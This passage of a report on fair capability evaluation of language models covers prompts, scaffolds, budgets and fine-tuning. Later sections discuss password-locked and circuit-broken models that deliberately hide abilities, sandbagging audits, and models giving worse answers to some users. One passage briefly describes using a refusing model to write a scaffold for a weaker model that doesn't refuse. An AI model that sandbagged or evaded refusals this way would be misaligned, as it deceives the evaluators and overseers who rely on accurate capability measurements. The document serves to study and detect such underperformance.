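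Aali and colleagues' results show how this can happen to models. Their baseline was a shared HELM prompt that doesn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. On a benchmark of medical calculations, o3 Mini scored 34.0 per cent with it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0. o3 Mini is a reasoning model, so it works through intermediate steps anyway, while Claude was running without its reasoning mode. With the best prompt for each, o3 Mini scored 34.7 per cent and Claude 35.3, so the shared prompt had handicapped only Claude.

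Across all six models, the best prompts raised scores by about 6 points on average and changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. Not every ranking change is meaningful, given the margins of error. On one general benchmark, o3 Mini scored 77.1 per cent to Claude's 76.3 before the prompt change and 78.4 to Claude's 80.6 after it, but most of these scores have margins of error of around 3 points. Choosing the best method by its final score also slightly exaggerates the gain, but the step-by-step prompt alone produces nearly all of that gain.

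Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that the AI Security Institute tunes its elicitation separately for each model, because some respond particularly well to worked examples and others are sensitive to temperature. Separate tuning is better for establishing what models can do. A shared prompt is fairer when a company wants to replace the model in a product without rewriting the prompt. Testers who need a shared prompt can limit the harm by choosing it carefully. *LEVANTE-bench* tried eight prompts on five models and looked for the one whose lowest score across the models was highest.

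Giving each model its best prompt is fair only if the search for that prompt is similar for every model. A developer that works much harder on prompts for its own model than for a rival's will probably win the comparison. Aali and colleagues avoided this by allowing every model the same number of trials, 16 with one search method and 13 with another.

### Prompts that give away the answer

Testers can accidentally give away the correct answer in a prompt. *JudgeSense* describes a set of 75 items that included comparisons between two candidate answers. The correct candidate always came first, so a model that always chose "A" looked perfect.

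Worked examples can leak answers too. One may be nearly identical to a test item, or together they may suggest which answer is most common. Leidinger and colleagues cite research finding that models tend to overuse answers that appear often in the prompt or near its end. If all three of the bank's sorted letters went to the mortgage department, and most of the test letters belong there too, the model could score well while hardly using their contents. The tester can check for this by deleting the new letter from the prompt and leaving everything else. If the model still names the right department more often than guessing would, the rest of the prompt contains clues to the answer. For multiple-choice tests, shuffling the options is a simple check. Ku did this with the law school questions and found no significant change for any of eight models.

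A prompt can also fit the test too closely without containing any answers. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50 per cent with every prompt. Each score has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 20 will be about 63 per cent on average. That prompt will look much better than the others, but its expected score on new tasks is still 50 per cent.

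Separate sets of tasks prevent this mistake. The AI Security Institute takes its worked examples from a training set, chooses between techniques on a validation set, and scores the chosen ones on a test set. The training and validation sets together form the development set. Aali and colleagues did the same with a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They took examples from 6,725 problems, used 100 to choose between prompts, and used 1,000 others for the final score.

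The development set also has to be large enough. For one benchmark, Aali and colleagues had only 35 questions for examples and 35 for choosing between prompts. With a prompt chosen by one search method, the open model Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5 per cent on the separate test set, compared with 64.7 per cent with the HELM prompt that the method was supposed to improve on. A test set can reveal such a failure only while it stays separate. A tester who rewrites the prompt after seeing the final score has turned the test set into a development set and needs new tasks for the next score.

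## Which tools, scaffolds and computing budgets are fair

A scaffold acts throughout the run, whereas a prompt is fixed once the tester chooses it. At each step, the scaffold can help the model fairly, do the model's work for it or hinder it.

### What a scaffold does in one run

One run of the agent that repairs the calendar program might go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the crash report and a description of the tools, and the model responds with a command to search the code for "February".
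2. The search finds 900 lines. The scaffold keeps the first 200 and adds them to the transcript.
3. After 60 rounds, the scaffold has the model summarise the early rounds and puts the summary in their place.
4. The model outputs a remark about date formats but no command. The scaffold tells it to continue.
5. The model submits a repair. The scaffold may end the run, let the model revise the repair, or report whether it passed the checks.

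A tester can build each of these steps so that it only removes an obstacle, or so that it does some of the task.

| Part of the scaffold | Removes an obstacle | Does some of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message | Explains how to call the tools | Names the faulty file |
| Tools | Let the model read and edit files | Include a program that locates date errors |
| Returned results | Cuts output that would not fit | Picks out the lines that matter |
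| Summaries | The tested model condenses its own notes | A stronger model writes them |
| Continuation | Tells a stalled model to go on | Suggests a new approach to this bug |
| Submission | Accepts a slightly misformatted answer | Uses hidden checks to pick the best of several repairs |

The entries on the right can be fair if the user already has them, as when a firm's programmers own a program that locates date errors. But the result can't then support the claim that the model located the errors. The entries in the middle are not always harmless. If the faulty line was number 640 of the 900, the scaffold cut it and so caused the failure.

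Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, measured how much the continuation step can matter. In the main test, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, played ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. Whenever Codex stopped before the end of a game, a short script told it to keep working towards the goal and suggested rereading the description if necessary. One version of the instructions told Codex to continue until it had finished, and the other told it to stop and report when it ran into difficulty or was unsure how to proceed. Nobody answered these reports, and the script gave no advice about the game, but the second version still scored 1.4 to 7.3 points higher, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. On a set of command-line tasks, the same change made little difference.

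Rodionov then had the script restart the level after a lost game, which Codex had previously done itself. This added no information, because the game description already covered when to restart, but it closed 34 to 60 per cent of the gap to a scaffold designed for these games. That scaffold also supplied no game rules. It mainly sorted the observations by level and attempt, and required Codex to keep a written account of how the game worked. It beat the general scaffold by 18 points with the weakest model setting and by 7 with the strongest.

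The automatic restart is fair if the claim is that a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, since restarting is incidental to that ability. It is unfair if the claim is that the model can manage a long job unsupervised, because the script then does part of the job by deciding when to start again.

The restarts may also have helped by making the model work longer. They tripled the cost of the test with GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, but at the strongest setting they raised the cost by only 5 per cent and the score by about 2 points. Rodionov's experiments can't separate the effects of better control from those of more computation.

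### What a larger budget adds

The AI Security Institute studied computation more directly. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used one simple scaffold and five benchmarks:

- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert-level questions from many academic fields, with no multiple choice.
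- FrontierMath: 12 very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.
- Terminal-Bench: 86 practical tasks on the command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 software engineering tasks.
- HealthBench Hard: 100 medical conversations, scored against doctors' criteria.

They also reused the institute's earlier results on 71 hacking exercises and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. This brought the total to 12 models.

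Each run on the main benchmarks could use 5 to 30 million tokens, and each run on the hacking tests could use 50 or 100 million. When the transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier rounds with a summary the model had written, a technique called context compaction. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the scaffold ended the run if the model kept submitting equivalent answers.

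Each model ran ten times on each task in the main benchmarks. In five runs, the model was told after each submission whether it was correct (on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other five, it was told only that the scaffold had saved its answer. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct.

The table compares scores at these budgets with scores at the largest budgets other testers typically use. The figures after ± show the spread across the six models.

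| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Increase | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78-fold | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10-fold | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4-fold | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9-fold | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 625-fold | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

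The two large gains varied so much between models that the average is a poor guide to any one model's gain. The FrontierMath result is also based on 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems. Some of these public problems may also have been in the newer models' training data.

Testers already allow large computing budgets for the two software benchmarks, and the study less than doubled them, so the small gains there don't show that computation is unimportant. On HealthBench, a 625-fold increase made almost no difference, which is better evidence that extra computation matters little for that benchmark.

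Even on HealthBench, how the model uses its tokens matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. The share of medical conversations that reached a set standard rose from 50 to 78 per cent, but patients, like the bank's customers, can't pick out the best of several answers. On FrontierMath, the same split added only 3 points on average and lowered the scores of three of the newer models, probably because a hard mathematics problem needs one long run.

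### Feedback on wrong answers

Telling a model that its answer is wrong can help it a lot. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the corresponding gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

Like counting the best of many attempts, this feedback is fair only if the user can check answers. A programmer can run tests, though perhaps not the hidden ones that a benchmark uses. But someone who asks an expert-level question because they don't know the answer can't tell the model whether its answer is wrong. For that person, the relevant gain from the larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam is the 8.3 points that McFadyen and colleagues found without feedback. Even this figure is generous, because a run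 counted as a success even if the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

### When a score has levelled off

To judge whether a still larger budget would help, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

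This gives the number of points that a tenfold increase would add if the score kept rising at the same rate. Remaining growth below 1 point counts as weak. By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the hacking exercises, but all six had levelled off on HealthBench.

The threshold is low, so a model that counts as "still improving" may be gaining very little for a great deal of money. Because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling only has to add just over 0.3 points. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and ten runs of each, four extra successes are enough. The curve also can't fall, since a solved run stays solved.

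Models can also level off for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models both stopped improving before the limit. McFadyen and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had got as far as it could, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

Newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether this was because the newer models solved more tasks, solved the same tasks more reliably, or needed fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks other than The Last Ones, which is a single task. They were more reliable on five of the six and needed clearly fewer tokens on only four. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. A test with a small budget would therefore have missed some of the progress, but not all of it, because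 newer models also tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets.

Readers often can't tell which budget a published score reflects. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, and found no stated token limit in 42 of them.

### Letting the model run code

A tool can change a score more than a large increase in the computing budget does. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 329 combinatorial problems, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. For each problem, the model had to produce an arrangement that met every condition or correctly report that none existed.

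Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 18.5 per cent of the problems, less than the 30.7 per cent it would have scored by always answering that no arrangement exists. With up to eight rounds of running Python code, it solved 70.5 per cent and rose from eleventh place to fourth. GPT-5.5, which came first in both conditions, improved from 66.9 to 80.9 per cent. Six leading models gained an average of 28 points, but one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, did slightly worse with tools.

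The Python environment included logic solvers, programs that search for an arrangement once someone has written the conditions in logical form. Only about 30 per cent of the programs Sonnet ran used these solvers, while 60 per cent were simple searches that it had written itself. In both cases, Sonnet had to turn an English description into correct code, and the computer then went through the possibilities. This is a valuable ability, but it is different from finding the arrangement by reasoning.

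The 18.5 per cent probably understates what Sonnet can do by reasoning, because Pati and colleagues ran it without its reasoning mode, though they turned on a reasoning setting for eight of the other models. They suggest that the tools partly made up for the lack of reasoning. All the models had a limit of 16,384 output tokens, and some of the others ran out before finishing. Reaching the limit caused 128 of Claude Opus 4.7's 189 failures without tools. A tester who wants to know what a tool adds should compare it with the best condition without tools, with reasoning turned on and enough output tokens to finish.

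The 70.5 per cent figure is more useful to a company that wants Sonnet to solve scheduling problems, because the company can let Sonnet run code. Neither figure fairly measures how well Sonnet reasons.

### The same model in different scaffolds

The arrangement of the model calls can matter too. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 on questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The questions require such things as web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each in three scaffolds:

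- In ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and using a tool until it has an answer.
- In Planner-Actor-Rater, one model call divides the task into parts, another carries them out with tools, and a third reviews the progress and may ask for changes.
- In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, and a fresh call then receives the plan and carries it out.

On the Level 2 questions, Opus scored 56 per cent with the ReAct scaffold and 84 per cent with Planner-Actor-Rater. GPT-5.5's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points on the same questions. Comparing the two models on a single scaffold could therefore lead to quite different conclusions depending on the scaffold chosen.

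Starace predicted before collecting the data that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. At Level 1, this was true of the three Claude models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku (the weakest), 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus (the strongest). At Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus depended on the scaffold at least as much as Haiku. Perhaps Opus found the Level 1 questions easy enough to answer with any scaffold.

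The 28-point gap may be partly due to the scaffolds' tools rather than their structure. ReAct had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Those two helped Opus by similar amounts, as one would expect if the tools accounted for much of the difference.

Another problem is that Starace completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs, largely because of a fault in the software connection to Anthropic's models. The 28-point gap excludes the runs with this fault and shrinks to 14 points if they count as failures. Excluding them seems reasonable, since the fault has nothing to do with the scaffold's quality. But the fault occurred when a model fetched web pages, so the remaining runs may include too many questions that needed little browsing.

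Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, mainly to control costs. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may help partly by replacing the missing reasoning. If so, the gap would be smaller in normal use.

The comparison is cleaner for Haiku, because Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools. Under planner-then-executor, which writes the plan in advance, Haiku answered only 22.6 per cent of the Level 1 questions, well below its score in either of the other scaffolds. So the arrangement matters even when the tools are the same, and more structure can lower a model's score. Starace recommends trying at least one alternative scaffold to find out whether a score is fragile. When comparing models, a tester should put similar effort into finding a good scaffold for each, as with prompts.

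### When a stronger model writes the scaffold

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a hard case for the view that a model can do whatever it does in a good scaffold. Qian and colleagues had stronger models write scaffolds to help GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, answer questions about what people know, believe and want, such as where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were out of the room. Each stronger model received 195 questions with their answers, which it could use to test and improve its scaffold. Qian and colleagues then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions.

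GPT-5.4-mini scored 49 per cent without a scaffold and 91 per cent with the best one. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 62 per cent without a scaffold.

The builder saw few of the questions, and the scaffold had to work on all of them, which suggests that this help was legitimate. But Qian and colleagues also found that 86 per cent of the answers in the best run came directly from code or fixed rules in the scaffold. In another run, which scored 88 per cent with a scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7, all of the answers did. On one of the four benchmarks, the wording of a question often reveals whether the character saw what happened, and a program can answer nearly every question from such clues.

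A run in which code and rules answered all the questions does not show that GPT-5.4-mini can answer 88 per cent of them. The ban on help that contains part of the answer therefore also has to cover code that works out the answer.

Qian and colleagues suggest that scaffolds mainly recover abilities that the small model has but doesn't use reliably. They point out that the gains were largest where the model's unaided score left the most room for improvement, with a correlation of 0.75. This is weak evidence because the gain is the score with the scaffold minus the unaided score, so a low unaided score increases both the gain and the room for improvement. If a program scored 88 per cent regardless of which model it was attached to, its gains would correlate perfectly with the room for improvement, even if the models contributed nothing.

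Their explanation probably accounts for some of the gain. All 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini made sure its answers were in a usable format, which removes a real obstacle. But the results don't show how much of the gain came from such measures.

GPT-5.4-mini also wrote scaffolds for itself, without a stronger model supplying the method, and these raised its score to between 66 and 71 per cent. This is good evidence that it can write a useful program when it has 195 solved examples and a coding environment, but not that it can answer a single question of this kind unaided.

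Scaffolds helped a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, less. They raised its average score from 76 to 87 per cent, but in 9 of 20 comparisons on individual benchmarks it did worse with a scaffold than without one. On the benchmark with the most deeply nested beliefs (what Anna thinks Ben thinks, and so on), its average fell from 82 to 77 per cent. A tester who relied on these scaffolds would have underestimated what Gemini could do on that benchmark.

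### Credit for the model or for the system

There is a good case for crediting the whole system. If a weak model and a clever scaffold break into a hospital's network, the damage is the same whichever part did the difficult work. People always use agents with some kind of scaffold, and they care about the result. A test for misuse should therefore include any scaffold an attacker could get, even one a stronger model wrote. For example, an attacker might ask a model that refuses harmful requests to write a harmless-looking general scaffold, then use that scaffold with a weaker model that doesn't refuse.

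But crediting only the system can lead to bad decisions about the model. If code answers all the questions, withholding the weights of GPT-5.4-mini achieves nothing, because the code works without them. A system's score can also be useless for comparing models. Qian and colleagues tried a human-designed scaffold for questions about beliefs. GPT-5.4-mini scored 93.9 per cent with it and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94.1, though they are 27 points apart without a scaffold. The scaffold may have removed an obstacle that affected only the smaller model, or it may have done most of the task for both, and these two scores aren't enough to tell which.

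A tester can learn how much the scaffold contributes by swapping the model for a much weaker one that can still follow simple instructions. If the score hardly changes, the scaffold accounts for most of it. If the score drops sharply, the system needs something that the original model has and the weaker one lacks. This is more informative than removing the model altogether, because some scaffolds fail without a model even though they use it only to copy out a number.

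The tester should also run the original model in a minimal scaffold. In *MathConstraint*, Sonnet solved few problems without Python. An accurate claim is therefore "Sonnet can solve most of these problems by writing and running programs", which includes the tool that the result depends on.

The system's score matters most for decisions about use or misuse. For a claim about the model's weights, the tester should count only abilities that the scaffold doesn't supply. If the tester can't tell whether the model or the scaffold supplied an ability, the report should attribute the result to the system and describe its parts.

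### Why a curve is better than a single score

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 gave scores for different amounts of reasoning, and a tester can plot scores against any kind of budget. Pati and colleagues made a rough curve of this sort by taking runs of up to eight tool rounds and counting how many reached a correct final answer within one, two or four rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by three of their models.

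| Model | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.5 | 41.0 | 63.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 33.7 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 |

Which model does better depends on the number of rounds, so results from only one setting would be misleading. At two rounds, Llama appears to be five times as good as Sonnet. At four, they are about equal, and at eight, Sonnet solves more than twice as many problems as Llama.

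Sonnet gained 28 points when the number of rounds rose from two to four, and 37 when it rose to eight. It also ended about a third of its runs without formally submitting an answer. Both facts suggest that it would have solved more problems with more than eight rounds, so the 70.5 per cent is best read as a minimum, though we can't tell from the table how many more it would have solved.

Llama's score stops rising at two rounds because Llama submitted an answer in every run, after 1.8 rounds on average. A larger budget would therefore have made no difference, though an instruction to check the answer before submitting might have. A flat curve shows only that more of the same resource doesn't help in this configuration.

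The figures on the left side of the table need more caution. Nobody told the models how many rounds they had, so they didn't plan for a smaller number. Pati and colleagues therefore describe these figures as lower bounds, and some are clearly too low. GPT-5.5 solved 66.9 per cent of the problems with no tools at all, but only 63.2 per cent within four rounds. If it had known about the four-round limit, it could have ignored the tools and presumably done at least as well as without them. Sonnet's drop of 37 points when the number of rounds is halved likewise reflects how late it finished, rather than how well it would have done with a stated limit of four. Measuring that would require running the test again and telling the model its limit.

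McFadyen and colleagues recommend giving every model the same wide range of token budgets and reporting the score across that range. Because token prices differ, a buyer may prefer to see scores plotted against dollars spent. In Starace's ReAct scaffold, Opus cost more per token than Sonnet but less per correct answer at Level 1 ($0.24 versus $0.44), because Sonnet used more tokens and got fewer answers right.

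The fair point on the curve depends on the user. For The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues put the cost of a run of up to 100 million tokens at about $80. The criminal group with €10,000 could afford more than a hundred such runs, so a test that stops at one million tokens is weak evidence of what the group could do. For a customer who asks a chatbot one question and accepts the first reply, the fair point is at the low-budget end of the curve.

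## Fine-tuning as evidence of what a model could already do

Unlike prompts and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The tester continues the model's training on a comparatively small set of examples, such as crash reports paired with good repairs. Suppose a model repairs 5 of 100 bugs before an afternoon of fine-tuning and 60 of 100 new ones after it. The tester can't tell from these two scores whether the model could already repair bugs and the training only got it to do so, or whether the examples taught it how.

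Harding and Sharadin consider a fine-tuned model a different model. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning an old model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. A success after fine-tuning therefore doesn't count as the original model's success, but they accept it as indirect evidence of what the original could do. If a model can do a task after fine-tuning that takes very little computation compared with its original training, it probably had the ability already. They suggest that limited fine-tuning could replace a long search for the right prompt, and that the amount of computation it takes could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

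### Uncovering an ability and teaching one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) illustrates the difference between eliciting an ability and supplying it with prompts for translating single French words. If a model translates well when told to imitate a professional translator, it already had the ability, but if the prompt contains a French–English dictionary, the ability came from the prompt. Fine-tuning makes this harder to check, because any dictionary in the training examples ends up spread through the weights, where nobody can simply read it.

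Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure how much usable information the training put in. Just before the model trains on each example, they record the probability p it gives to the correct answer and convert it into a cost of −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one sixteenth costs 4. After training, they measure the average cost on new examples. The excess description length (EDL) is

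EDL = Σ (loss on example i just before training on it − average final loss on new examples), summed over all training examples.

For instance, suppose two models each train on 100 examples and go from 4 bits per answer to 1 bit. One drops to 1 bit after a single example, so its EDL is 3 bits. The other improves steadily and averages 2.5 bits per answer over the training, so its EDL is 150 bits. Their results before and after training are identical, but the second model took in 50 times as much information.

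Fine-tuning on a single example can be enough when the example only has to identify the task, as many worked examples in prompts do. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?". One worked example rules out two of them without teaching the model any arithmetic.

In experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models of up to 14 billion parameters, Donoway and colleagues report that when training uncovers an existing ability, the information gained per example falls steadily as the training set grows. When training teaches a new ability, the gain per example rises at first. Teaching a model a related multiplication skill beforehand replaced this initial rise with a steady fall and cut the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100. When they shuffled the answers, the EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should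 when nothing learned can carry over to new examples.

The measure depends on the training method, so results from a careful tester and a careless one can't be compared. It can also mislead when a model is learning the answer format as well as the task. The model needs only a few examples to learn the format, and this quick learning can look like evidence that it already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer.

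### Where to draw the line

When training changes very few parameters, it is hard to explain the improvement as teaching. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. A hundred 32-bit numbers hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. That is too little to store a French dictionary, for example, so the training must mostly have redirected what was already in the other weights.

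However, 400 characters are more than enough to state the rule for carrying in addition. If a model can perform a task after only a little training, that is good evidence it already had the ability when the task requires a lot of knowledge, but poor evidence when someone could explain the whole task in two sentences.

A cut-off set as a percentage of the original training computation also allows too much further training when the original run was large. Suppose we say that training uncovers an existing ability if it uses less than 1 per cent of the original computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 10²³. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on more than 2 trillion tokens. Hardly anyone would say that so much training only brings out an existing ability.

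Donoway and colleagues offer a rough alternative. Some fine-tuning methods train only a small set of parameters, and they perform worse than full fine-tuning once those parameters have too much to store. This happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when the training uncovered an ability the model already had, and at 1 bit or more when it taught a new one. The gap between these ranges is encouraging, but the figures are empirical, and Donoway and colleagues say the theory behind them is still an open question. I don't expect a single number to work for every task, and comparing the model with one that lacks the ability is better.

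### Models that hide an ability behind a password

To test whether fine-tuning can uncover hidden abilities, researchers need a model known to have an ability that it doesn't show. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate a 1-billion-parameter one unless it received the password. The researchers then fine-tuned the password-locked model without using the password and measured how much of its performance returned, compared with its score when given the password.

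They did this for programming, mathematics, critiquing faulty code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. On tasks with long answers, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information about what to do than a complete program does.

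Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password. This suggests that the model had one general tendency to answer badly, though the locks with separate passwords were weaker to begin with. Training on a subject that had never been locked had little effect.

Fine-tuning failed to recover the full ability in three situations:

- **The examples were poor.** When the answers came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama but often far below its own performance with the password, however many examples it received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens tests like Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used answers from an earlier Claude.
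- **The model couldn't imitate the examples well.** Training on reference criticisms of code left a large gap. Training on criticisms from the model that had supplied the good answers for the locking closed nearly all of it.
- **There were no examples, and the locked model almost never succeeded.** Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, because it strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts. This often worked for programming, but a model that imitated a very weak mathematician produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

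The last of these matters most for abilities beyond those of human experts, since nobody could write the examples.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) introduced "circuit-broken" models, which are locked models designed to be harder to unlock. They start out as password-locked models, and further training makes their internal states, as well as their outputs, differ when the password is missing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested both password-locked and circuit-broken models again with several methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without the password. "Base" models have had only general training on text, while "instruct" models have also learned to follow instructions.

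| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Tester writes the start of the answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning of a small added set of weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |

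Prompting clearly beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models. On the circuit-broken base model, writing the start of the answer worked about as well as fine-tuning, but solved examples did not. No method in the table did well on the last model.

These results do not show that prompting is generally better. Niyigaba and colleagues compared training sets of four to sixteen examples, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Small training sets also made the results erratic. In the comparison of training-set sizes, the open model Qwen3-32B had a prompt telling it to answer wrongly. After fine-tuning on four examples, it averaged 64 per cent on MMLU, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs. With sixteen examples, it averaged 74 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A tester who fine-tunes once on four examples and sees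 no improvement has therefore learned very little.

Niyigaba and colleagues also recovered abilities without any training, by switching off some of the network's attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens. They chose heads whose activity became less connected with that of related heads when the model answered badly. With these heads off, a Mistral model instructed to answer wrongly scored 53 per cent on MMLU, up from 24, and Qwen scored 65, up from 27. Switching off randomly chosen heads didn't help.

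Removing parts of a network gives cleaner evidence than fine-tuning that the model already had an ability, because removal can't teach it law or biology. But the tester has to compare the model performing well with the same model performing badly, and so already needs some way to bring out part of the ability. For the password-locked models, the researchers did this by writing the start of the answer.

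### Improvement in models with nothing hidden

A method that unlocks hidden abilities may also improve models that aren't hiding any. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, two of them password-locked, and another team tried to identify the locked ones. The second team fine-tuned models repeatedly on a single correct solution from a stronger model. This fully restored both locked models' performance on the tasks where they were underperforming, although the researchers confirmed one result only after the game.

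The training sometimes did more than undo the lock. On a set of hacking exercises, it raised one locked model's score by 36 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The other 23 points must have come from something else, such as better use of the tools or new knowledge from the example. Training also raised one of the unlocked models' scores by 10 points on graduate-level science questions, which contributed to the team's wrong conclusion that the model was locked.

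Noughts and crosses was the clearest case of teaching. After training on one winning game, most models won nearly every time. The opponent always answered the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the game it had seen. Testing against an opponent that varied its play would have shown whether the models had learned anything more general.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing deliberate underperformance may be easier than detecting it. An improvement is useful whatever its cause to a developer who only wants to avoid underestimating a model, but the cause matters when judging what the original model could do.

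### Artificial locks and natural hidden abilities

Researchers know of only a few natural cases of hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues mention models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. These models could have given better answers but didn't, much like a password-locked model that hasn't received its password.

Natural hidden abilities may be harder to bring out than password-locked ones. They may depend on the context in complicated ways, whereas a password lock can be a simple switch in the network. In most of Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, the locked model had also been specially trained to do the task well with the password, which may have made the good answers easier to recover. A model that underperforms deliberately might also adapt to the training, for instance by doing well on the training examples while continuing to fail elsewhere.

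Greenblatt and colleagues tested one of these worries on small networks that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some networks learned the task first and were locked later, while others were locked from the start of training. The networks locked from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small.

Artificial locks may be harder to undo in one respect, because they result from deliberate training to give bad answers, whereas an ability may be hidden naturally just because nobody has used the right prompt. The experiments show that fine-tuning can recover abilities that prompts don't reveal, but the number of examples it took is a poor guide to how many a natural case would need.

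### A comparison that separates uncovering from teaching

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could already convert ordinary dates into the Republican calendar, which France used for some years after the Revolution. It had twelve months of 30 days and a few extra days at the end of the year. When asked plainly to convert dates, the model converts 4 per cent of them correctly.

The developer also has a control model of the same size and design, trained on the same texts except those that mention the Republican calendar. The tester fine-tunes both models on the same examples and scores them on 200 dates not in those examples.

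| Training examples | Tested model, correct | Control, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% |
| 20 | 81% | 12% |
| 200 | 88% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 94% |

The 20 examples improved the tested model by 77 points and the control by 9. Since the control had no existing ability to uncover, its improvement is an estimate of how much the examples teach. Most of the tested model's improvement therefore came from something it had before the fine-tuning. The bottom row alone could not have shown this, because 2,000 examples are enough to teach the conversion to a model that starts without the ability.

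If the control had also reached 81 per cent with 20 examples, the comparison would only have shown that the examples were enough to teach the ability. The tested model's success would not have shown whether it had the ability before fine-tuning.

The control has to be as good at learning as the tested model. An older or smaller model may improve less just because it learns more slowly. The tester can check this by inventing a calendar of similar difficulty and training both models on 20 examples of it. If the tested model reaches 14 per cent and the control 13, a difference in learning speed can't explain the result for the Republican calendar.

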